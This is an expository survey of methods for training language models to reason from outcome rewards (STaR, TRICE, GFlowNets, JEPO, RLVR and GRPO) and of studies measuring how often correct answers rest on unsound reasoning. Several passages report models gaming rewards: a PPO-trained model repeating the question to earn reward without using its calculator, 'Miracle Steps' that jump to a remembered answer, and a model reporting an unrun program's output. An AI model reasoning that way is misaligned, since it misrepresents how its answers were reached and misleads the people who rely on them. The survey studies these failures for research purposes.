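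The second part of TRICE reduces noise. It subtracts c × ∇log P for the newly written rationale from each update, where c is the share of successes on the other questions in the batch. The subtracted term averages to zero, so the expected update stays the same. If c is 0.9 and the new rationale is right, the update shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the new rationale is wrong, training raises the probability of the stored rationale with weight 1 and lowers that of the new one with weight 0.9. As the model approaches a perfect score, the updates and their noise shrink toward zero.

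Phan and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks with about 150 training questions each. They kept the PaLM 2 model fixed and trained only a set of numbers placed before the prompt. The rejection-sampling baseline draws four rationales and averages the gradients of the correct ones, much as MaxRL later did. The table shows greedy accuracy in per cent without human-written rationales.

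| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without noise reduction | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both. The paper's discussion also lists rejection sampling among the methods TRICE outperformed, but rejection sampling had the better figures on GSM8K.

TRICE probably outperformed STaR because it learned from more questions and more rationales. By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct rationale for almost 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks, while STaR had found one for 91.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and 80.2% on GSM8K. STaR had also nearly memorized its rationales on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so greedy decoding would return the same ones in the next round.

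Phan and colleagues give examples of right answers with bad rationales, though they didn't formally evaluate the reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the model had to find the number of letters in Samantha's last name, which is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters. The sound solution doubles the four letters of Grey to get 8, adds 2 to get Bobbie's 10, and subtracts 3 to get 7. The model counted five letters in Grey, doubled them to 10, and forgot to add the 2. The two mistakes cancelled out, and it answered 7. Such cases were much rarer on GSM8K than on the mostly multiple-choice BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where a guess is more likely to be right.

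### Sampling in proportion to the posterior

TRICE's target moves as the model changes, so a popular rationale can still gain on a rare one. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, fixed the target instead. They used a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, a training method that teaches a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. The reward for a rationale is the probability that the original model would write it and then the right answer:

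reward(z) = P₀(z | x) × P₀(y | x, z).

This is proportional to the original model's posterior. If training succeeds, the model writes z₁, z₂ and z₃ in the original ratio of 1 : 10 : 4. The sound path's share doesn't change, just as it doesn't at the ideal optimum under a KL penalty.

A small test shows how this differs from maximizing reward. Hu and colleagues asked a language model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, taught it to give valid numbers but left it strongly favouring some of them, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training, which here aimed to make every number equally likely, made the distribution almost perfectly even.

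They then trained GPT-J to add and subtract step by step with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers, all involving three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

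The model trained with PPO learned to write rationales that repeated the question's expression and never used the calculator. These rationales earned a high reward because the original model gave repetition a high probability. The GFlowNet was less affected because it spread its probability over many rationales, but it still did poorly without the 50 worked examples.

The posterior also favors rationales that the original model finds likely, and these aren't always good reasons. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model to write a short rationale and then classify a sentence from a movie-review dataset as objective or subjective. Its most common rationale for subjective sentences, at 26%, was that the review was "about a movie review". That doesn't make a sentence subjective, and the same phrase made up 7% of the rationales for objective ones.

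### From fixed datasets to RLVR

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes two successors to STaR. V-STaR also uses the rejected rationales to train a verifier that picks among the model's answers. Quiet-STaR has the model generate short rationales throughout ordinary text instead of only before an answer.

RLVR has since largely replaced this family of methods. Singh and colleagues trained on fixed batches of samples because constant resampling took too much compute for large models. RLVR draws new samples as the model changes, which brings back the feedback loop that copying a fixed batch avoids.

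### Rewarding the probability of the answer

All the methods so far except the GFlowNet treat an accepted rationale as simply right. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer after a rationale, which allows a finer measure. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability in a method called JEPO. After the model writes a rationale z, its reward is log P(y | x, z), the log-probability that the model now gives the stored answer y. A second part of the update directly raises the probability of y after z. JEPO needs no checker, so it also works when the answer is a long proof.

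The simplest version maximizes the average of log P(y | x, z) over rationales. By Jensen's inequality, this average can never exceed the logarithm of the average probability, which is the marginal likelihood:

average of log P(y | x, z) ≤ log of the average of P(y | x, z).

The gap can be large. If half the rationales give the answer a probability of 1 and the other half 0.01, the average of the logarithms is −2.30, while the logarithm of the average is −0.68. The simple version therefore penalizes an occasional bad rationale much more than marginal likelihood does. JEPO's main version narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities over several rationales before taking the logarithm. Tang and colleagues found that, with four rationales per question, this version did about as well on MATH test problems as reinforcement learning with a checker.

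Another reward is P(y | x, z) itself, without the logarithm. This equals the average reward from sampling an answer and scoring it 1 if it matches y exactly and 0 otherwise, so the objective is still expected reward. Tang and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are no noisier than those from scoring sampled answers, and usually less noisy.

Both rewards give more credit to a rationale that strongly indicates the answer. The invented probabilities below are for the answer 4 on the field-goal question, first for a model that has to derive it and then for one that memorized it in earlier training.

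| Rationale | Works it out | Remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 36 = 4 (sound) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 41 − 37 = 4 (spurious) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| "Bironas's kick was longer" (vague) | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Suppose a group contains one of each rationale and the reward is the probability. In the first column, the two explicit equations each have an advantage of +0.26 and the vague remark has −0.52, so training favours writing the calculation out. In the second column, every advantage is smaller than 0.01 because the model gives the right answer whatever it has written, so the reward barely distinguishes between the rationales. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would magnify these differences, whatever caused them.

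The spurious equation scores as well as the sound one in both columns. Answer-probability rewards can discourage vague reasoning, but they can't separate sound equations from ones that give the right answer by coincidence, because 41 − 37 implies 4 just as strongly as 40 − 36 does. A rationale that contains a mistake and then states the right answer also scores highly.

### How the rewards compare

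In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards on a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters. They used MATH and DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems, with 32 samples per question. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding, then with random sampling, averaged over two runs.

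| Model and data | 0/1 reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the answer-probability rewards did slightly better than the 0/1 reward in all but one case, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward. With random sampling, the log-probability reward did much worse. They explain that the logarithm heavily penalizes giving the right answer almost no probability, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

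These scores count right answers, so they can't show whether the rationales became sounder. The length of the rationales gives some indication of when training preserves them at all. On the mathematics problems, log-probability training shortened them at first, but they later grew back to hundreds of tokens. On proofs, Llama's rationales shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and Qwen's from 226 to 5, and neither recovered. The models then predicted the proofs about as well as models trained to write them with no rationale. With the plain probability reward, the rationales stayed long but the models learned almost nothing, because the probability of reproducing a whole proof exactly is close to zero.

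Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation for the collapse. Before training, longer rationales tended to come with a lower probability for the stored answer, which would push the model towards shorter ones from the start. Penalties that kept the rationales long made the results worse. Tang and colleagues eventually got better results on long answers with JEPO than with ordinary fine-tuning, but they trained about ten times as long.

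## When sound reasoning wins across many questions

On the field-goal question alone, 40 − 36 and 41 − 37 earn the same reward. Their rewards differ when the model also trains on other questions, because finding the two kicks a question names and subtracting their lengths works every time, while 41 − 37 works only when the answer is 4. Since the model uses the same parameters for every question, each success of the general method can make the model more likely to use it on the others.

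This is why Guu and colleagues expected other training examples to reinforce the sound reading of "yellow hat". They suggest that updates from spurious programs may cancel out because they follow no consistent pattern, while updates from correct programs push the model in the same direction.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose twenty questions have the same four probabilities as the field-goal question. One logit controls the sound method on all twenty, and every other equation has its own logit. On a single question, an expected-reward step of size 1 raised the sound logit by 0.014 and the spurious z₂ logit by 0.14. With twenty questions, the sound logit rises by 0.014 for each, or 0.28 in total, while each question's z₂ logit still rises by only 0.14. The sound path's share of accepted probability rises from 6.7% to 7.8% on every question, whereas training on one question lowered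 it to 6.1%.

The break-even point against z₂ is ten questions, because z₂ starts out ten times as likely as the sound path. z₂'s lead still grows with nine questions but shrinks with eleven.

The calculation doesn't require the shared method to be sound, so a bad habit that earns rewards on many questions benefits in the same way. This may be why Guu and colleagues' marginal-likelihood model came to refer to people only by position. Every person in every scene has a position, so programs that use positions could earn credit throughout the training set.

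*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can favour a general method in a small case. The paper studies a one-layer transformer, a much simpler version of the network behind language models, on a task that requires following links through a graph. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the model can't solve the task without writing intermediate steps. Training nevertheless leads it to an algorithm that moves through the graph one point at a time and also works on longer chains than those in the training data. This happens only if the training data include enough simple examples. As their share shrinks towards zero, learning becomes infeasible.

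### Questions that get no help from the rest

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, measured how well the updates from different mathematics questions agree. They looked at hard questions, on which the model's initial pass rate was below 10%, and excluded those for which it never produced an accepted sample during training. The model improved on about half of the remaining questions, but its pass rate on the others stayed below 10% even though some of its samples earned rewards. The same happened with all three models they trained, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

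For the smallest model, they took 100 questions from each group, drew 1,000 samples per question and averaged the gradients of the accepted ones. The gradients from easy questions pointed in similar directions. The gradients from questions that never improved had little in common with those from any group, including their own.

The accepted solutions to these questions also had worse reasoning. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning from 0 to 5, they scored well below accepted solutions to the hard questions that did improve, and the gap widened during training. One question asks for the volume of a region in which x, y and z can't be negative. The model describes the region as a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, gives its area as 256, multiplies by an unexplained 1/8 and gets the correct answer, 32.

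More reward didn't close the gap between the two groups of hard questions, even when Chen and colleagues reused earlier accepted samples so that every question had exactly one accepted sample in each group of eight. They also had GPT-5 write similar problems and simpler subproblems for each stuck question. The model learned many of the subproblems easily, but this helped little with the original questions.

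These results fit Guu and colleagues' argument, but they compare questions rather than paths. Each gradient averaged all the accepted solutions to a question, so the experiment can't show whether a sound solution would have agreed better with the rest of the training set than a spurious one to the same question. The argument also fits what happened when training went on for longer. The model suddenly began to earn high rewards on some of the stuck questions while its accuracy on the validation questions fell, which would make sense if it was learning those answers one by one.

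### The hit-rate theorem

A more formal argument applies even to a single question. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from how often each kind of reasoning ends in the right answer. Let *a* be this *hit rate* for sound reasoning and *b* the hit rate for unsound reasoning. Sound reasoning can still end in a wrong answer, for example if the model copies its result incorrectly into the final answer. Their main assumption is that *a* is greater than *b*. They also assume that the group of samples is large enough to give stable averages and contains both accepted and rejected answers.

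Let s be the share of samples with sound reasoning. The average reward is the pass rate:

p = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(p(1 − p)). The expected advantage of a sample with sound reasoning is therefore

(a − p)/σ = (1 − s)(a − b)/σ,

and that of a sample with unsound reasoning is

(b − p)/σ = −s(a − b)/σ.

Since a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second is negative. In the ideal case, sound reasoning always reaches the correct answer and unsound reasoning never does. If a model then reasons soundly 10% of the time, its sound samples get an advantage of 3 and its unsound samples get −1/3.

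Wen and colleagues conclude that s rises steadily during training. They also expect a to rise and b to fall, which would widen the gap between them and make s rise faster. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, since a base model may have learned wrong ideas that happen to give right answers, which training could then reinforce.

The size of the gap depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' solutions on MATH-500 with reference solutions and found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning. The paper attributes this to mathematics problems having so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. But when models had to choose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly and gave a flawed critique.

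The proof would also work for any other division of the samples into two kinds that reach the correct answer at different rates. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why responses get longer during training. If long solutions are right more often than short ones, the same algebra gives the long ones a positive advantage.

### A shortcut hidden in the average

The unsound hit rate, b, is an average, and some kinds of unsound reasoning can reach the correct answer far more often than others. The next two examples use invented numbers and don't come from Wen and colleagues. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its samples, guesses in 50% and uses an unsound shortcut in 20%.

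| Kind of reasoning | Share of samples | Hit rate | Expected GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 0.90 | +0.68 |
| Guess | 50% | 0.20 | −0.73 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 0.95 | +0.79 |

The pass rate is 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.56, and σ is 0.496. Guesses and shortcuts together have a hit rate of 0.41, below 0.90, so the assumption holds. As the theorem predicts, unsound reasoning has a negative average advantage, −0.29. But this average combines guesses, which training discourages, with a shortcut that has a higher advantage than sound reasoning.

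The average, b, also rises during training, because guesses disappear and shortcuts make up more of the remaining unsound samples. Once there is less than one guess for every 14 shortcuts, b exceeds 0.90, so the assumption fails and sound reasoning has a negative advantage.

### From a positive advantage to a higher probability

The last step of the argument, from a positive advantage to a rising s, needs another assumption. With the same numbers, the sound reasoning could consist of 30 different paths and the guesses of 50, each with a probability of 1%. The shortcut could still be a single path with a probability of 20% if the model always wrote it in nearly the same way.

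If every path has its own logit, a GRPO step of size 1 changes that logit by the path's probability times its expected advantage. Each sound path's logit rises by 0.01 × 0.68, or about 0.007, while the shortcut's logit rises by 0.20 × 0.79, or about 0.16. The table compares this with a model that has only three logits, one for each kind of reasoning.

| | Before | After, one logit per kind | After, one logit per path |
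|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30.0% | 38.8% | 29.3% |
| Guess | 50.0% | 36.6% | 48.1% |
| Shortcut | 20.0% | 24.6% | 22.7% |

In the last column, sound reasoning loses probability even though every sound path has a positive advantage. The shortcut's logit rises about 23 times as much, and because probabilities must add up to one, its growth lowers the sound paths' probabilities more than their own updates raise them. Wen and colleagues' conclusion would follow if each path's log-probability rose in proportion to its advantage alone, but here the change also depends on how often the model samples the path.

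With one logit per kind, every sound sample raises the probability of all the other sound paths, and sound reasoning gains more than the shortcut at first. A language model is somewhere between the two cases. Its sound solutions to a problem may share steps with each other and with solutions to other problems. The more they share, the closer training comes to what Wen and colleagues predict. So getting from the theorem's advantages to probabilities still requires something like Guu and colleagues' argument about consistency.

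### Reweighting or new reasoning

The experiments behind the theorem respond to a challenge from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, many of them in physics, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

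Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. Almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved were ones the base model could also solve. The researchers also measured the probabilities a base model assigned to solutions written by its trained version. Those solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write, though this test covered only two problems.

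Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers. Someone guessing at random on AIME would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes the same weakness more generally. It defines Cover@τ as the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are right, and shows that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.5%, where a few lucky answers are enough for a question to count.

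### Requiring the reasoning to be right

Wen and colleagues' alternative, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. Suppose a model writes G solutions to a question, and D of them have the right answer and sound reasoning. The chance that K solutions drawn from the G include at least one of these is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of D. If a model writes 1,024 solutions, 20 of them with the right answer and only two of those sound, its pass@64 is 73% and its CoT-Pass@64 is 12%.

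They used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with DAPO, an open RLVR recipe based on GRPO. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked the reasoning for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. Because its verdicts on the same solution sometimes varied, it judged each one three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable.

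On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which the model can't have memorized because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

Some of the base model's accepted solutions use clearly invalid reasoning. One problem concerns a rhombus whose four corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On another problem, it wrote a program to solve the wrong equation and, without running it, reported the correct answer, 259, as the output.

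Training helped much less on the other test sets. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, the trained model was no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and more varied answers.

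### How far the judge can be trusted

The judge sometimes approves flawed reasoning and sometimes rejects sound reasoning, and at large K a single mistake can decide a question. If a model has 20 flawed solutions with the right answer and the judge wrongly approves 5% of such solutions, there is a 64% chance that it approves at least one. Running the judge several times on each solution helps less than it seems to if the judge tends to make the same mistake each time.

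Such mistakes would mostly raise the base model's score, because it has more flawed solutions for the judge to approve, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions could explain it. If the base model has only one sound solution to a problem and the judge rejects it, the base model gets no credit for that problem, while a trained model with many sound solutions still gets credit if one is rejected. Accepting a solution when at least one of three verdicts is favourable reduces this risk, and Wen and colleagues also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But the comparison involves only one trained model.

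Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about lucky answers, so they read some of the solutions themselves. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and looked for at least one correct chain of thought.

| Problems | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

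So most of the base model's rare successes on these problems included a sound solution. But the AIME samples are tiny, and each model had its own list of rare successes, so the table doesn't establish which model had sound solutions to more problems overall. Yue and colleagues also point to programming, where the starting models still overtook the trained ones even though passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But in the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that RLVR can extend what a model can solve in both programming and mathematics.

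*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* offers a way to reconcile some of these results. The researchers tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. This training had no accepted path to reinforce, so it could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. These results are also based on final answers, and the reasoning was not checked.

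*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that RLVR helps when the model's most common kind of output is correct and does harm when the correct kind is present but rare. The example with one logit per path follows the same pattern because its sound reasoning is spread over many rare paths.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that RLVR adds no new methods, sound accepted paths could still become more common relative to spurious ones. The theorem describes this kind of reweighting, since it applies only if the model already produces some sound reasoning and predicts that this reasoning will become more common.

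### Whether sound paths gain on spurious ones

Wen and colleagues ran the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B to see how the reasoning changes during training. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, below the 50% DAPO's developers reported. Wen and colleagues split the roughly 17,000 training questions into easy ones, which the base model had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and hard ones, which it had not. They tracked the pass rate and the share of accepted solutions that the judge rated sound.

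That share rose from the first steps and kept rising on both groups of questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. The rising share is better evidence than the theorem that training selects sound paths, because it compares sound and spurious solutions that earned the same reward. If every path had its own logit, the sound share could rise only where sound paths were already more common.

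The rise was slow, though. After 180 steps, the pass rate on most easy questions was close to 1, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the accepted solutions. On the hard questions, the average pass rate grew faster than the sound share.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no such rise in a similar experiment, reported in *FAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems and used Qwen3-32B to look for logically invalid steps. Accuracy improved steadily, while the share of accepted solutions that were flawed stayed at about 30%. If the pass rate doubles and that share doesn't change, sound and flawed accepted solutions both become twice as common. Sound reasoning then becomes more common, as the theorem predicts, but its share of accepted solutions doesn't rise.

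The two studies used different models and different judges, so either difference could explain the disagreement. A strict judge could also hide an improvement, because if it always objects to a certain fraction of good solutions, the measured share of flawed ones can't fall below that fraction. Ding and colleagues found that several models they tested as judges often objected to trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions, though they considered stronger models more accurate.

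*Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, a 2025 study, used language models to classify errors in individual reasoning steps on GSM8K. After RLVR, the steps fitted together better, especially on problems that the model had newly learned to answer. The study warns against treating this as proof of validity, because steps can be consistent with one another without forming a valid solution.

The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning was much larger on ProverQA, a set of logic problems. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward for the final answer and a small one for the right format. On the hard problems, correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, while the share of responses that a GPT model judged sound rose from 9.0% to 22.0%. If all the sound responses also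 had the right answer, the share of all responses that were right but unsound rose from 37% to 69%, and the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose only from about 20% to 24%.

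## How often right answers rest on unsound reasoning

The shares of sound reasoning in those training runs came from language models acting as judges. In a few studies, people read the solutions with correct answers and found serious faults in anywhere from about 1% to all of them, depending on the model, the questions and the marking rules.

### Six ways to be right by accident

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives the most detailed count. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The trained model answered each of 170 questions from four test sets four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. Four annotators with substantial training in advanced mathematics then read the 680 responses, sorted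 those that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and revised the list.

| Kind of failure | What the model does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Transforms an equation without checking that the step is allowed | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
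| Miracle Steps | Writes invalid or disconnected steps, then suddenly the correct expression | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a convenient special case that turns out to be the right one | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Competition questions often ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, so a wrong fraction can still produce the right answer. In one example, faulty reasoning gives a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but both fractions lead to the answer 29. In an example of Miracle Steps, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line without explanation.

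Overall, the annotators judged 152 (37.7%) of the 403 right answers they labelled from this model to be spurious. The appendix doesn't say how the researchers drew these 403, but it refers to four responses per question, and 403 out of 680 is a plausible score for this model. The sample therefore probably includes nearly all the model's right answers, not just suspicious ones. The counts for the six kinds add up to 131 instead of 152, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

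The rate varied widely between test sets. The figures below also include a second model, which the researchers trained with a reward for its reasoning.

| Test set | Right answers | Judged spurious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

Right answers to hard questions tend to rest on unsound reasoning more often because the model reasons soundly in fewer of its attempts. Suppose that, on easy and hard questions alike, sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 5% of the time. If the model reasons soundly in 80% of its attempts at an easy question, only 1.4% of its right answers come from unsound reasoning. If it reasons soundly in 5% of its attempts at a hard question, 51% of its right answers do.

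The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same solutions. Its judgments matched the annotators' 88% of the time, but most of its mistakes were flagging solutions the annotators had accepted. It classified 45% of the right answers as spurious, compared with 35% for the annotators. On MATH-500, it flagged 94 solutions and the annotators flagged 44. An automatic judge's count of spurious solutions can therefore be more than twice the human count, especially where most solutions are sound.

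### Recalled answers

The researchers suspected that Miracle Steps came from memory. The model might have seen the question and its answer in earlier training, failed to find a derivation, and written the remembered answer anyway. To test this, they made the model give its final answer without any reasoning, used beam search to collect up to 64 of its most likely answers, and checked whether the correct one was among them. The correct answer appeared for 83% of the Miracle Steps cases and 63% of the other spurious solutions.

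This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't trace the answers to the training data. If the correct answer is a small whole number, it can easily appear among 64 guesses even if the model has never seen the question. The share of correct answers among the 64 candidates ranged from 33% to 73% across the four test sets. If Miracle Steps were more common in the sets with guessable answers, a gap would appear without any difference in memory. The sample may also be small. If the comparison used the 21 hand-labelled Miracle Steps solutions, a 20-point gap amounts to about four solutions.

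### Stronger models on questions that invite shortcuts

To see whether larger models had the same problem, the researchers chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 answered each question once, and people read the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Judged spurious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
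| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions that had already produced spurious solutions. Newer models have also replaced all four tested. The o4-mini figure may be too high even for these questions, since that model often left out steps and the annotators couldn't always tell whether its method was valid.

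One of the 32 questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

The answer is one. A short proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are the same. Applying this to each bracket and multiplying the results shows that the left side is always at least 32ab. The two sides are equal only when 1 = 2a, 2 = 2b and 2a = b, which gives a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both answered correctly, but their reasoning had gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and stated that there were no more, which skipped the main difficulty of the problem. GPT-5 overlooked the case where a denominator is zero.

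### Competition problems and graded proofs

Right answers rest on unsound reasoning even more often on olympiad problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MathOlympiadEval dataset, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for final answers. Graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning in three rounds of review.

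| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

About half of the right answers had sound reasoning, but none of those on the IMO problems did. An IMO problem may ask for every function with some property, and the answer is often something simple like f(x) = x. Guessing this is much easier than proving that no other function qualifies. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions they sampled contained flaws, but their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers there that had sound reasoning, so the text seems to have reversed the figure.

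The results were even worse in an earlier analysis of 455 IMO shortlist problems, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarizes. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer, its whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0.

The models of mid-2025 did better on somewhat different problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, asked models for full solutions to 112 problems from recent competitions that check only the final answer. They kept the solutions with right answers, and judges, most of them former IMO contestants or national finalists, marked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores for final answers, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The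 paper also reports that 59.5% of o3's answers had a correct proof, but doesn't make clear whether this means all its answers or only the right ones, so the share of its right answers with valid proofs was between about 60% and 70%.

The judges in this study were fairly consistent. Two of them marked about a tenth of the proofs in the corpus and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so e would be about 5%.

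### Newer models and harmless slips

The newest count based on human review comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The test excluded multiple-choice questions and those that required only factual recall. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, and language models separately did the same for all of them.

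The models gave 154 right answers, of which 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. Yeadon and colleagues then examined what each error did to the argument:

- Eight errors were in an approach that the model abandoned or in a step that it later repaired.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes too small to change the answer.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

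Only 1.3% of the right answers therefore lacked a valid argument. In one of these two, the question was how many eigenvalues of an equation (the values at which it has a solution) lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that the positive eigenvalues came in identical pairs. The two it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. If the question had asked for those below 11.8, the model would have counted both or neither instead of one.

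These figures are less certain than they look. The physicists and the language models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The graders also had access to the right answer, which may have made them less likely to flag errors in solutions that reached it. Eight other language models of varying strength averaged 59% accuracy at separating the 24 flawed solutions from the 130 clean ones, where guessing would give 50%.

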